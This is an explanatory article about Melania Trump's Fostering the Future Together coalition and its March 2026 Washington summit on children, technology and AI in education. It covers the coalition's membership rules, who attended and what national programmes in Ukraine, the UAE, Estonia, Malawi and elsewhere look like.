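# Melania Trump's Fostering the Future Together summit on AI and children, March 2026

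## What is Fostering the Future Together, and how was its summit organised?

Fostering the Future Together is an international coalition of first spouses, who are the wives and husbands of national leaders or the people countries name to fill that role. Melania Trump, the first lady of the United States, launched it in September 2025 to promote technology, particularly artificial intelligence (AI), in children's education. On 24 and 25 March 2026 she hosted its first full meeting in Washington. The first day was a working session at the State Department, with panels on teaching software, AI in education, online safety and digital literacy. The second day was a roundtable of first spouses at the White House. The White House, in *First Lady Melania Trump's Fostering the Future Together Assembles Leaders* (2026), counted 45 nations and 28 technology organisations. Members join by making public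 commitments, which are not legally binding.

Fostering the Future Together is easily confused with Fostering the Future, another of Melania Trump's projects, which is a US programme for young people from foster care. Bolt (2026), in *First Lady Melania Trump Unveils a Major New Financial Program*, covered the launch of that programme's Fostering the Future Accounts, which are meant to help foster youth financially. The White House also uses the name in this sense in *First Lady Melania Trump Welcomes Children Adopted from Foster Care* (2026), an account of a reception on 30 November. The Washington Times (2026) mixed the two up when it opened its report on the March summit by calling the coalition "Fostering the Future". The foster-care programme is domestic and has its own funding and partners, so money announced for it is not for the coalition.

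### An office without powers of its own

The US Constitution does not mention the first lady, and no statute gives her authority to make policy. Federal law lets White House staff assist a president's spouse, but only in connection with the spouse's help with presidential duties. She cannot sign an agreement on behalf of the United States, order an agency to act or introduce a bill. Most of her counterparts abroad are in much the same position.

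As first lady, Melania Trump can invite people and draw attention. In *A view from DC*, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, who runs the Washington office of IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, placed the coalition in a tradition of "shadow diplomacy" by first ladies and gave two precedents. Hillary Clinton used a speech on women's rights to press China on a matter that could have caused a diplomatic quarrel if the White House itself had raised it, which is a fair example of how an informal position can be useful. The other precedent, Eleanor Roosevelt, suggests that lasting results took a formal post. She was a driving force behind the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but she did that work after leaving the White House, when President Truman had appointed her as a US delegate to the United Nations.

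A coalition run from the first lady's office therefore has to rely on other parts of government for authority. The State Department took replies to the invitations and provided its building for the first day. The White House's science and technology office included the coalition in an agreement with South Korea. Judging by the greetings in Melania Trump's prepared remarks, published in the White House's *First Lady Melania Trump Launches Fostering the Future Together* (2026), several officials with formal powers attended the working session, including the education secretary, Linda McMahon, the deputy secretary of state, Christopher Landau, and Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US rules on children's online privacy.

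In the same remarks she listed "sponsoring new tech-focused legislation" among the ways the coalition would reach its goals. The role of first spouse does not carry the power to do that, so a government or legislator would have to take it up. The same is true of nearly everything else the coalition hopes to see happen in schools.

### From Be Best to the coalition

Melania Trump's main project in her husband's first term was Be Best, a public awareness campaign best known for its work against cyberbullying. The Washington Times reported that she revived it in his second term. In Zweifel-Keegan's judgement, the original campaign mostly promoted existing government programmes and stayed within the United States.

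She launched the coalition on 23 September 2025, at a gathering of leaders and spouses alongside the 80th session of the UN General Assembly in New York. Its mission, in her words, was "to ensure that every child can flourish in the digital era." The White House's *First Lady Melania Trump Launches a Global Coalition for Children* (2025) set out four aims for the first phase:

- to give priority to children's personal development;
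- to unify separate efforts on children, technology and education;
- to work with companies on access to new education technology, "including artificial intelligence, robotics, and blockchain";
- to exchange solutions covering both the advantages and the risks of AI.

Only the last of these four aims mentions risk. The White House has described the coalition as building on Be Best, and both include online protection, but the emphasis has moved. The aims support Zweifel-Keegan's argument that safety has become one part of a larger plan for career readiness and national competitiveness, in line with the administration's general preference for adopting new technology over restricting it.

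Robotics and blockchain were the two less expected technologies on the list. Robotics reappeared six months later, when a humanoid robot walked into the White House beside the first lady. The launch announcement gave no classroom use for blockchain, a form of shared digital record best known as the basis of cryptocurrencies. Blockchain was also not among the summit's four topics, and Melania Trump did not mention it in her published remarks on either day.

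The White House (2025) announced on 30 October that South Korea was the next country to join, through a new Technology Prosperity Deal with the United States signed on the occasion of President Trump's visit to Asia. The deal mainly covered cooperation between the two governments on AI and other emerging technologies. The Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president, drew it up in coordination with the first lady's office. According to the White House's *The Republic of Korea Joins First Lady Melania Trump's Fostering the Future*, the text reflects her initiative with language on the responsible use of technology for children, teachers and parents and on protection from online dangers.

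The White House called this agreement the first of its kind for the coalition. It put a first lady's project in a document between governments, which she could not have arranged on her own authority. Even so, South Korea apparently did not attend the summit, as it was not among the countries she greeted by name at the State Department in March. It was represented at the coalition's gathering in New York that September, according to the Indian news agency IANS's *Melania Trump expands child-tech coalition* (2026). The membership rules treat belonging to the coalition as separate from attending its meetings.

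### How a country joins

The White House published those rules on a page for prospective members. Membership starts with a formal invitation from Melania Trump to a first spouse "or equivalent leaders". The rules describe no way for a country without one to join. The invited spouse then replies to the email in the invitation or contacts the State Department. A spouse who could not attend the summit in Washington could still join and take part in later events.

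Members then make a public commitment, stating in writing or aloud what their country is doing to make advanced technology available to children, teachers and parents, and to protect young people online. The White House gave examples, including national digital literacy programmes, AI tutoring tools that support teachers, training for parents, and tools for reporting online harm. The rules refer to "ongoing efforts", so a member can satisfy them by describing an existing government policy. They set no minimum or deadline, and do not require members to report back.

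Two passages also differ on whether spouses join "by making public commitments" or make the commitments after joining. This seems to be a drafting slip, but if the commitments come after joining, a country counts as a member before it has promised anything. IANS put the total at 57 countries in September 2026, but that figure alone does not show how many had made a commitment.

There is no fee to join, but each country pays for its own travel and for whatever its commitment involves. The White House said major technology companies had agreed to make their tools available to participating countries "either at no cost or very low cost". Zweifel-Keegan noted shortly before the summit that the scope of those offers was not yet public. Members also receive a branding package for their country, a minor benefit that reflects how much of a first spouse's work is publicity.

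Members are then supposed to assess the available technologies with their own governments and discuss how to use them in teaching, adult training and the design of places to learn. In the Philippines, for example, first lady Liza Araneta-Marcos was asked at a coalition luncheon in New York to bring the initiative to the summit of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. Ayeng (2026), in *Liza advances child protection*, reported that she then met government agencies and the Child Protection Network in Manila, with Melania Trump's adviser Marc Beckman taking part. Araneta-Marcos described the meeting as productive and said that much remained to be done. The first spouse's role in this arrangement is to convene the meeting, and the agencies that attend will be responsible for running and paying for any programme that results.

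### The special envoy

The State Department official whose work is closest to the coalition is the Special Envoy for Best Future Generations. Charles Harder held the post in March 2026, and Charity Wallace held it by September. The American Foreign Service Association, the diplomats' professional body and union, lists Harder as appointed in 2025 and classes him as "Other" rather than as a career diplomat (AFSA, 2026). Harder is a Los Angeles lawyer best known for winning the wrestler Hulk Hogan a $140 million jury award against the publisher Gawker.

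The envoy's brief is much wider than classroom technology. The State Department's description of the office, reproduced by OpenSanctions, a database that includes public officials, covers the protection and well-being of children worldwide. It focuses on food security, education, healthcare, water and sanitation, and on ending child labour, trafficking and the recruitment of children into gangs and armed conflict. It does not list AI or online safety.

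At the summit, Melania Trump greeted Harder along with the more senior officials and thanked them all as "champions" of the coalition. It is unclear how much of the organising he did. His post is probably useful to her project mainly because it puts an official who is responsible for children's issues and has a diplomatic title in the department that handles the coalition's membership.

### Two days in Washington

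The launch announcement promised a first meeting in the first quarter of 2026, and the summit took place with less than a week of the quarter left. Its two days had different purposes and guest lists.

The working session on 24 March was open to first spouses, their senior advisers, technology companies and selected organisations. Each first spouse could bring up to two representatives. Participants sat around a large U-shaped table in a State Department auditorium, where Melania Trump gave the opening speech and then left, as the news agency AP (2026) reported. The panels that followed covered four topics:

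- EdTech tools, meaning software and devices made for teaching and learning;
- AI in education;
- safety and protection online;
- digital literacy, the skills that people need to use technology competently.

The White House had billed these panels as "interactive think tank discussions" in which participants would identify best practices with companies and education experts. AP described a more conventional format, in which panellists gave presentations on what their countries were doing. Olena Zelenska of Ukraine, for instance, spoke in the session on AI, and Sara Netanyahu of Israel spoke in the one on online safety.

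Companies met the delegations over lunch, which the organisers closed to the press. The programme also included a technology exhibition, where first spouses and their advisers could try products and talk to the firms that made them. Zweifel-Keegan, going by the agenda, called the design "a mixture of policy roundtable and trade show". The trade-show half may well have been more useful to a delegation from a country with little money for school technology. The public knows less about that half, because governments and companies would have begun discussing terms at the closed lunch.

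The roundtable on 25 March, held in the East Room of the White House, was meant for first spouses alone. They planned to hear how others were supporting children's well-being in the digital age and to discuss their shared commitments. Officials from nine countries, including the United States, presented national strategies for bringing technology into education (White House, 2026). About four in five of the 45 countries did not present at the roundtable, though some had spoken on the first day and any could submit a commitment in writing. When South Korea joined in October, the White House had described a more demanding meeting, in which members who had already begun carrying out their commitments would make recommendations based on that experience.

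Melania Trump's keynote speech covered AI that adapts lessons to the individual child, humanoid robots as teachers in the home, and technology as a source of economic growth. On the first day she had invited members to host regional meetings, carry out research, form partnerships and work with a neighbouring member. On the second she also invited them to form a committee and draft laws to protect children. She set no deadlines for any of this work.

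Zelenska founded an older body of the same kind, the Summit of First Ladies and Gentlemen, and several of its participants attended the Fostering the Future Together summit. According to that body's account, *First Ladies and First Gentlemen gather at inaugural Fostering the Future Together*, the event ended with participants reaffirming the importance of international cooperation in making technology serve children's education and safety. The account includes no joint declaration.

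In September 2026 Melania Trump announced four further regional meetings before the end of the year. She would lead one in Miami in December, tied to the G20 group of large economies. The first lady of the Philippines would lead one in Manila, Marta Nawrocka of Poland one for Europe, and Diani Prince-Drew of Saint Kitts and Nevis one for the Caribbean. On 10 November, the White House's *First Lady Melania Trump's Fostering the Future Together Grows Its International Momentum* (2026) still listed all four as planned for 2026.

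## Who took part, and who did not?

Melania Trump welcomed 43 countries by name in her opening remarks at the State Department, two fewer than the 45 her office had announced. The White House published these greetings as prepared, and they are the fullest public record of who came. They list the countries she expected, so actual attendance may have differed slightly.

| Region | Countries greeted by name | Number |
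|---|---|---|
| Europe | Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Estonia, France, Georgia, Kosovo, Lithuania, Malta, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Poland, Romania, Serbia, Slovenia, Ukraine | 15 |
| Africa | Burundi, Cabo Verde, Congo, Equatorial Guinea, Gambia, Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Morocco, Nigeria, Senegal, Seychelles, Sierra Leone | 13 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Antigua and Barbuda, Aruba, Belize, Bolivia, Costa Rica, Dominican Republic, Ecuador, Guatemala, Panama, Paraguay, Saint Kitts and Nevis | 11 |
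| Middle East | Israel, United Arab Emirates | 2 |
| Rest of Asia and the Pacific | Bangladesh, Palau | 2 |

Two of the 43 are not members of the United Nations. Aruba, a Caribbean island, has its own government but belongs to the Kingdom of the Netherlands. Kosovo declared independence from Serbia in 2008, and Serbia, which sent its first lady to the summit, does not recognise it.

"Congo" meant the Democratic Republic of the Congo, not the neighbouring Republic of the Congo. Its first lady, Denise Nyakeru Tshisekedi, came at Melania Trump's invitation. Her presence is unusually well documented because of a dispute over an incident at her hotel, which TRT Afrika's *DRC, Rwanda clash over alleged breach of Congolese first lady's security* described. The Congolese embassy alleged that, on the first day of the summit, Rwandans had tried to break in. Rwanda's embassy replied that an unarmed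 guard from a Rwandan delegation staying in the same hotel had met her security agents by chance in a hallway. According to The Standard's *Rwanda-DRC tensions escalate after hotel scuffle involving First Lady*, delegations from the two countries were in Washington for mediation talks at the time. Rwanda was not among the countries Melania Trump greeted.

### Does the list add up to 45?

The United States and Saudi Arabia could account for the gap of two. Both were in a sample of 14 member nations that the White House gave when it announced the guest numbers on 19 March, and the other 12 all appear in the greetings. Adding the two to the 43 makes 45.

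Some of the guests' counts would fit a total of 45 if the White House added the United States, as host, to 44 visiting countries. The President of Slovenia's *The largest global gathering of spouses of heads of state to date* reports 44 participants. A statement from the Nigerian first lady's media aide, quoted in TVC News' *Tinubu Meets Trump at White House AI Summit* (2026), also gave 44 nations. The White House did include the United States among the nine countries that presented national strategies on the second day.

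This remains a guess. The March announcement listed Saudi Arabia as a coalition member, but that does not prove that anyone came from there. According to the White House, Melania Trump also told her guests on the second day that 45 of them had travelled to be there, and a count of travellers would not include the United States.

Côte d'Ivoire could instead be one of the missing countries. Dominique Ouattara's *Ivorian-American cooperation* (2026), published on the Ivorian first lady's website after a US diplomat visited her on 3 March, announced that she would take part. Her country is not among the 43. She may have cancelled, or she may have attended without being mentioned in the speech.

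Press counts varied more widely. AP reported "more than 40 countries". IBTimes UK's *Melania Trump Delivers Brief Opening Remarks at 'Be Best' Summit* and MEAWW's *Melania Trump in and out in just 7 minutes on Day 1* (2026) gave the lowest figure, 38, without explaining it. It might have been an early count of confirmed delegations. Dhaka Tribune's *Dr Zubaida Rahman attends closing session of Global Coalition Summit* reported more than 45. By April, Melania Trump was citing "almost 50 nations", according to the White House's *First Lady Melania Trump Leads Call for Shared Commitment to Transform Lives* (2026). The total was probably in the mid-forties, but the material the White House has published isn't enough to confirm exactly 45.

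### First spouses and other representatives

In its greetings, the White House named countries but not most of the participants. Other records identify first spouses from at least 15 of the 43 countries.

The best-known participants were Olena Zelenska of Ukraine, Brigitte Macron of France and Sara Netanyahu, the wife of Israel's prime minister. Macron spoke after Melania Trump on the second day. Zelenska's network, the Summit of First Ladies and Gentlemen, also listed Armanda Begaj of Albania, Sirje Karis of Estonia, Lucrecia Peinado of Guatemala, Diana Nausėdienė of Lithuania, Tamara Vučić of Serbia and Aleš Musar of Slovenia. Musar, the only man among the 15, spoke with Melania Trump in Slovenian, her first language, and passed on greetings from his wife, President Nataša Pirc Musar.

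Several African first ladies besides Tshisekedi came to the summit. Oluremi Tinubu of Nigeria, a former senator, attended the White House session. Ghana's government said in a statement carried by GhanaWeb (2026) that Lordina Mahama was in Washington for the summit. A photograph published by The Washington Times shows Fatima Maada Bio of Sierra Leone in a line with Melania Trump, Macron and Marta Nawrocka of Poland.

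The same photograph shows two women who were not first spouses. Princess Lalla Hasnaa, a sister of King Mohammed VI, represented Morocco, and Sheikha Alyazia bint Saif Al Nahyan, a member of Abu Dhabi's ruling family, represented the United Arab Emirates. Both were eligible because the invitation extended to "equivalent leaders". Morocco and the Emirates were also among the countries that presented strategies that day.

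Bangladesh's participant was Zubaida Rahman, the wife of Prime Minister Tarique Rahman. *Zubaida delivers speech at Washington summit at US First Lady's invitation* (2026), from the national news agency BSS, reported that she gave a speech. According to Dhaka Tribune, she led a delegation of four that also included a university professor, an orthopaedic surgeon and a barrister. The White House allowed each spouse two representatives at the working session, one fewer than she brought, but that limit did not cover everyone who might travel with her.

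It is harder to tell whether the remaining 26 countries sent a spouse, a relative or an official. IBTimes UK, for example, mentioned representatives from Costa Rica, Romania and Belize without naming them. The White House described the guests on the second day as "first spouses from 45 countries", but at least two of them held some other position.

### The countries that were missing

Melania Trump named only two very populous countries, Nigeria and Bangladesh. She did not greet China, India, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil, Russia or Mexico. She also did not mention Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom, Italy or Canada, which left France as the only member of the G7 group of rich democracies besides the United States. Of the 43 countries, only France belongs to the G20, although Saudi Arabia would be a second if it did attend.

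Those absences matter for a coalition that hopes to influence how children learn with AI. China is the main rival of the United States in developing the technology, and India has more schoolchildren than any other country. Many of the countries that attended are small and have less influence than Germany or Japan over how companies design their products.

Some of the missing countries had shown interest earlier. At the coalition's launch in New York, South Korea's first lady, Kim Hye-kyung, met several other leaders' spouses. Asia Business Daily's *Held Under the Theme of "Fostering the Future Together"* named seven of their countries: Vietnam, Australia, Canada, Papua New Guinea, Türkiye, Lithuania and Slovenia. Only Lithuania and Slovenia were among the 43 in March. South Korea, already a member, was also missing.

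None of these governments seems to have given a public reason for staying away. Their absence is weak evidence of disapproval, because members did not have to attend and the White House did not say whom it had invited. Membership had grown to 57 by September, so some countries that missed the summit joined afterwards.

### US officials and the 28 technology organisations

Melania Trump greeted seven US officials by name on the first day. Four were already mentioned: Linda McMahon, Christopher Landau, Andrew Ferguson and Charles Harder. The others were Monica Crowley, the chief of protocol, who looks after visiting dignitaries; Mike Waltz, the ambassador to the United Nations; and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office. The Washington Examiner's *Melania Trump urges global first spouses to champion youth technology and education* (2026) reported that officials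 including McMahon were there to lead discussions. That would have given the administration a larger part in the panels than her greetings suggest.

The White House named eight of the 28 "technology entities":

- OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT;
- Microsoft;
- Google;
- Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram;
- xAI, Elon Musk's AI company;
- Palantir, a data-analysis company with large government and military contracts;
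- Adobe, which makes design software;
- Zoom Communications, the video-call company.

Melania Trump listed X, the social network, instead of xAI in her second-day speech. xAI had bought X in 2025, so the two names probably refer to the same delegation. She left Google off the list in her April speech, but AP reported that it was among the companies that met delegates over lunch at the summit.

The other 20 organisations do not appear in the White House's announcement or in Melania Trump's published speeches. Some may not have been companies, since "entities" is vague and the working session was also open to "select organizations". Figure, the company that built the humanoid robot, is an obvious candidate, but the White House did not say whether it was one of the 28.

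The missing names would help to show what kind of event this was. *Fostering the Future Together*, the White House's page for prospective members, listed learning-technology companies and online safety firms among its intended partners. The eight named companies are all large general technology businesses, and none works mainly in either field, though several sell products to schools. Some run the social networks and chatbots that child-safety campaigners most often criticise. If specialists in teaching or child protection were at the exhibition, they were among the 20 exhibitors that the public cannot identify.

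### The host's seven minutes

Melania Trump did not stay for the working session. According to IBTimes UK, a pool report, written by one journalist for the whole press corps, recorded her arriving at 10:01 a.m. and leaving at 10:08. The Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, also reported that she stayed about seven minutes, and noted that she skipped the discussions.

Left-leaning outlets were harsher. Raw Story's *Melania Trump calls global education summit* (2026) said in its headline that she "only bothers to stay for 7 minutes". Atlanta Black Star's *‘Seriously?’: Melania Trump Faces Explosive Backlash After Inviting 45 Nations* collected comments from social media. One person called the event a "publicity stunt", another thought someone with a background in education should lead it, and a third pointed out that her husband was dismantling the Department of Education. Others mocked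 her accent, which has no bearing on the summit. These few selected comments don't show how many people held any of these views.

Her spokesman, Nick Clemens, told AP that she looked forward to hosting the group at the White House the next day. MEAWW quoted a spokesperson as saying she would host the "full session" there. Neither answer explained why she had left.

Mrs. Trump's early departure is partly defensible, because the White House had designed the first day largely for the spouses' advisers, and a brief opening speech by a dignitary is normal at such events. But it had also said that she would host the working session, and some of her most prominent guests were speaking at it. Because she left early, she missed what Zelenska and Netanyahu said about AI and online safety in their own countries.

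### Was it a record?

The White House made several different claims about the summit's size. On 19 March it said that no first lady had ever hosted representatives of 45 nations at the White House in a single day. On 25 March it called the roundtable the largest international assembly a first lady had hosted there. In April Melania Trump said that no first lady had "welcomed so many leaders" to the building for diplomatic purposes in one day.

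Presidents have held gatherings at least as large. Barack Obama's Africa Leaders Summit in 2014 and Joe Biden's in 2022 each brought together more than 45 countries. Zweifel-Keegan, who cited both, still considered the range of countries at the first lady's summit unprecedented for an event hosted by the White House, because the presidents' guests all came from one continent.

The earlier summits do not disprove the March claims, which concern events hosted by a first lady, but they cast more doubt on the April version. Michelle Obama and Jill Biden each hosted a White House dinner for the visiting African leaders with her husband, so Melania Trump's April claim holds only if it means a first lady acting alone. It also depends on a loose definition of "leaders", since most of her identified guests were married to leaders, while many guests at the African summits were presidents and prime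 ministers.

The office of Slovenia's president made a narrower, more plausible claim that the Washington meeting was the largest gathering of leaders' spouses so far and the first truly global one. Slovenia was a guest with friendly ties to the host, so it was not a neutral judge, but its claim is consistent with the African summits.

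## What did the summit say about AI in education?

Three of the four topics at the working session were about learning: AI in education, EdTech tools and digital literacy. Some speakers on these topics wanted schools to teach with AI, using software that adapts lessons or does some of a teacher's paperwork. Others wanted children to learn about AI, including how it works and when to distrust it. Their priorities depended a good deal on whether schools in their own countries already had computers and an internet connection.

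The fullest public account of the panels is *Listening to the World on AI*, from the Center for Education Reform, a US group that campaigns for school choice. The center's founder, Jeanne Allen, attended the first day as a guest. Her notes mostly do not match speakers to panels, so it is hard to tell which discussion some remarks came from.

### Teaching with AI

In the session on AI in education, Olena Zelenska said that "education is no longer one size fits all", according to AP. The idea is that a teacher with 30 pupils has to choose one pace and one explanation for most of a lesson, while software can give each pupil a different exercise based on their last answer. Whether pupils learn more that way is a question for research.

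Lithuania's first lady, Diana Nausėdienė, also said that AI could personalise education and widen opportunity across social and economic lines. She described her country as a leader in access to AI within the European Union, but warned against teaching the technology without also insisting on high ethical standards. Serbia's speaker asked how to bring human ethics into AI. The speaker from the Seychelles worried that devices would make people lose their human touch.

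Linda McMahon, the US education secretary, led one of the sessions. She compared AI to the printing press and the internet, and said it could be "a powerful equalizer" for students. She had in mind digital assessments, immersive simulations and adaptive learning systems, which adjust the material to a pupil's progress. She said these tools should improve "human-centered classroom instruction", not replace it. That was more cautious than Melania Trump's speech the next day, in which she asked guests to imagine a humanoid teacher in the home.

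McMahon cited Alpha School, a chain of US private schools, as her example of AI used well. Its pupils cover their core subjects in about two hours a day on adaptive software, while adults called guides motivate them instead of giving lessons. Many of its campuses charge tens of thousands of dollars a year, so it is a poor illustration of AI as an equaliser. Few of the governments represented at the summit could pay for anything similar.

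Aleš Musar of Slovenia said countries tend to go through cycles of rejecting a new technology, ignoring it and eventually adopting it, and that the difficulty now was fitting AI into the curriculum. He wanted first spouses to use whatever "soft power" they had for children's education, and hoped the group would last, perhaps as a think tank.

The EdTech discussion had a practical purpose, since ministries would have to choose among products. The White House's page for prospective members had listed the kinds of product involved, including tutoring systems, coaching tools for teachers and AI models for learning languages, but it set no common standard for testing them. Allen wrote that a product marketed as responsible or ethically sound is not necessarily either, and that teachers need help to judge what they are offered. She also argued that parents who distrust the tools should be able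 to choose another school, including one that relies on books and discussion. Her organisation usually takes that position, but her point about product claims holds without it.

### Teaching about AI

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, gave the most specific account of what children should know. According to The Washington Times, he said every student should learn what algorithms are, how machine learning works, and what the technology's uses and limits are. He wanted schools to introduce this in age-appropriate steps from kindergarten to the end of secondary school. Christopher Landau, the deputy secretary of state, said children also need to understand how AI could manipulate them, and he wanted them to build with it "responsibly, not just consume".

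Rossana Briceño of Belize told the working session about programmes run by her country's education ministry to give more children technology and digital access. *Fostering the Future Together Global Coalition Summit* (2026), published by her own office, the Special Envoy for the Development of Families & Children, quotes her closing argument that "when we invest in digital access, we must also invest in digital literacy". For a small country this affects the budget, because a scheme to hand out laptops also has to pay for people who can teach children to use them well.

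Costa Rica's representative said that children now live in the digital world, so the question is who guides them through it. The country has begun carrying out national AI policies that focus on ethics and human safeguards. Kenya, North Macedonia and Israel also presented digital literacy as a national priority, according to Allen's notes.

The speakers agreed on digital literacy more easily because the term is broad. Kratsios was describing an introduction to computer science, while Briceño was talking about children who may only just have come online. A lesson plan that suited Kratsios's students might not help the children Briceño described, who probably need more help from adults outside the classroom.

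### The nine national presentations

The White House named only five of the nine countries that presented national strategies on the second day: the United States, France, Poland, the United Arab Emirates and Morocco. The other four were very probably Kosovo, Malawi, Panama and Sierra Leone. A photograph caption in the Associated Press's *Melania Trump Shares the Spotlight With a Robot* (2026) identifies nine people at the front of the East Room, one from each of those nine countries.

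Two other reports support this. The North Africa Post's *Princess Lalla Hasnaa Represents Morocco at ‘Fostering the Future Together’* lists Maricel Cohen de Mulino of Panama, Fatima Maada Bio of Sierra Leone and Gertrude Mutharika of Malawi among the speakers. It omits Prindon Sadriu of Kosovo, but Polish Radio's *Poland's first lady speaks at White House event on children and tech* (2026) says eight participants were invited to speak. If Sadriu was the eighth, those guests and the host would make nine speakers.

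Most of the speakers were first spouses or members of ruling families. The White House said "officials" presented "national strategies", but the speeches, as reported by the speakers' offices and national media, were closer to short statements of priorities. Brigitte Macron, for instance, spoke mainly about deepfakes and keeping young children away from phones, which has little to do with AI in lessons.

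Marta Nawrocka of Poland said more about schools. She argued that a child from a small town should have the same chances as a child from a big city, and that technology now makes this possible, but that devices and internet access were not enough. According to TVP Info, the Polish public broadcaster's news service, she thought the essential skills were critical thinking, using information and creating content instead of only consuming it. She said technology may increase inequality if schools neglect these skills. She wanted spending on infrastructure to be accompanied by spending on parents, children and teachers, and acknowledged that digital skills were becoming one of Poland's largest educational challenges. The Polish reports of her speech mention no specific school programme, budget or date.

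Several other speakers shared her concern about inequality. Princess Lalla Hasnaa of Morocco said the gap between those who benefit from technology and those left behind would grow unless countries acted together. According to Forum News' *First Lady Represents Sierra Leone at Global Summit* (2026), Bio said AI could improve education and healthcare, but only with policies that give children equal access to it.

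In a statement before the summit, reported in Telegrafi's *The First Lady is invited by Melania Trump to the White House*, Kosovo said that its pupils stood to benefit from the platforms and AI tools of the best-known American technology companies. The coalition had advertised similar benefits.

In her own speech, Melania Trump emphasized American competitiveness more than most of her guests did. She said Americans had a duty to make their children the most technologically fluent and highly educated generation in the world, which would secure "long-term economic superiority" for the United States. This argument was odd for an audience with representatives of more than 40 other countries, because they had come to hear how their children could benefit too.

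### Three national programmes

Ukraine described the most concrete system of any country on the first day. According to the President of Ukraine's *Olena Zelenska Arrived in the United States* (2026), Zelenska presented Mriia, a national education platform for pupils, parents and teachers that combines teaching materials, timetables, messages and assessment. A quarter of the country's educational institutions had joined by March 2026, and kindergartens were starting to use a version called Mriia.Preschool.

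She also described Diia, the app through which Ukrainians use government services, and Diia.Education, a related website that offers free teaching in digital literacy, data skills and online safety. Zelenska argued for all this by pointing to the war, saying that when millions of people fled their homes and Russian attacks destroyed buildings, the state stayed with them on their phones. According to Allen's notes, Ukraine's earlier spending on digital education had allowed teaching to continue when pupils could not reach their schools.

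AI played a smaller part than the session's title implied. Zelenska pointed to the WINWIN AI Center of Excellence, which Ukraine set up in 2025 to bring AI into important areas of public life. As her office described it, Mriia is mainly a shared record and communication system. It could still support a program that adapts to each pupil, which would need a record of what the pupil has studied and got wrong. But her office did not mention any AI tutor already in use in Ukrainian classrooms, and it gave no figures for cost or teacher training.

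The United Arab Emirates has gone further in teaching about AI. *UAE reiterates commitment to inclusive digital future for children* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, reported that Sheikha Alyazia bint Saif Al Nahyan gave a fairly general speech at the White House, calling for fair access to digital knowledge, skills such as critical thinking and creativity, and stronger partnerships with companies. A few days later, Al Nahyan (2026) wrote in a newspaper article, *How the UAE is using AI to build a better future*, that AI became a formal subject in public schools in the 2025–26 school year.

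The UAE teaches AI from kindergarten through every stage of school, according to its Ministry of Education. The youngest children learn about it through stories and play. Older pupils design simple systems, study bias and practise writing instructions for AI models. Schools teach the lessons within the existing timetable for computing and design, and the ministry gives teachers activities and lesson plans. By the time of the summit, the first year of teaching was well under way.

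Al Nahyan was also closer to the decision than most first spouses are to school policy. Her husband, Sheikh Abdullah bin Zayed, chairs the government's education council, and in WAM's *Abdullah bin Zayed* (2025) he called the new subject a strategic milestone. The delegation she led to Washington was more commercial. WAM named a minister of state and the heads of two companies, one of them the cloud-computing firm Core42, but nobody from the education ministry.

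Dubai has a separate scheme for private schools, which Al Nahyan's article does not mention. It covers grades 6 to 8 (roughly ages 11 to 14) and runs until February 2030. About 3,600 teachers are due to take part in phases, according to Gulf News' *Dubai announces new AI literacy programme for schools at World Governments Summit* (2026). The scheme, a partnership with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, offers teachers training, tools and assessments to teach AI within core subjects. In the first phase, the partners are designing the lessons with teachers from a few schools.

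Estonia has concentrated on giving older pupils AI tools to study with. President Alar Karis, whose wife, Sirje, attended the summit, announced a programme called AI Leap in February 2025. It was to provide AI applications to about 20,000 pupils in grades 10 and 11 from that September and train about 3,000 teachers, with the state and private donors sharing the cost. Vocational schools were to follow. According to Allen's notes, Estonia's contribution to the summit was about balancing innovation with child protection and considering AI in terms of children's rights. The notes do not mention AI Leap.

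### The US executive order

The American strategy is based on *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 23 April 2025. An executive order can direct federal agencies, but only Congress can approve new spending. This one set up a White House task force on AI education under Kratsios, the director of the science and technology office.

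The task force had to plan a national student competition, the Presidential AI Challenge. It also had to find companies, universities and charities to help produce online lessons on the basics of AI. The education secretary was to explain how schools and states could spend existing federal grants on AI, for example on tutoring, and to prioritize AI when awarding certain grants for teacher training. Under the order, teachers would learn how to reduce administrative work with AI and how to teach the fundamentals of AI in all subjects. The labor secretary was to promote apprenticeships in AI.

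The first lady was involved in AI education before the summit. At a September 2025 meeting of the task force, transcribed in Rev's *Task Force on A.I. Education*, a speaker thanked her for launching the Presidential AI Challenge the week before. The competition asked young people to apply AI to real problems. By June 2026 it had drawn in over 20,000 students, according to the White House (2026). They came from every US state, the capital and Puerto Rico, as well as from 49 American military schools abroad. Six student teams became national champions.

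That is a respectable turnout for a new competition, but US public schools have about 50 million pupils. The president has little power to reach the rest, because federal law bars the national government from dictating what schools teach. States and some 13,000 local school districts decide that. The Emirati government could add a subject to every public school in a single year, while the US federal government can publish materials, steer grants and hold competitions, but depends on districts to take an interest.

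### Schools that are still short of connections

For some of the countries at the summit, connecting schools is a more pressing problem than choosing an AI tutor. Malawi's information minister said in 2026 that the government planned to connect another 2,000 schools to digital services, which would double the total to 4,000. The World Bank is funding the work, according to the Digital Malawi Acceleration Project's *Minister outlines vision for a connected and inclusive digital Malawi* (2026).

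Nthunduwala Community Day Secondary School stands among tobacco and maize farms in Malawi's Kasungu District, at the end of a dirt road that floods in the rainy season. allAfrica's *The Tech Project Bringing Some of Malawi's Remotest Schools* described technicians installing a satellite internet terminal there, a week after the school got solar power. The school is one of 35 receiving laptops and other equipment from a project that a US foundation supports.

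Morocco is further along but still has large gaps. The North Africa Post's *Morocco showcases digital transformation strategy to US tech leaders* reported that the country's national digital strategy aimed to provide digital classrooms for 30,000 students by 2026, including in rural areas. Morocco has several million schoolchildren, so even meeting that target would leave most of them out. It also wants to train 100,000 young people a year for digital professions. In Bangladesh, price is one obstacle. Zubaida Rahman told the working session that her country was working to make education and AI tools free up to postgraduate level, which would be very expensive.

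The first day included two technical solutions to poor internet connections, one of which was to connect schools by satellite. Allen reported that Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's SpaceX, was serving more than 5.5 million students in over 25,000 schools.

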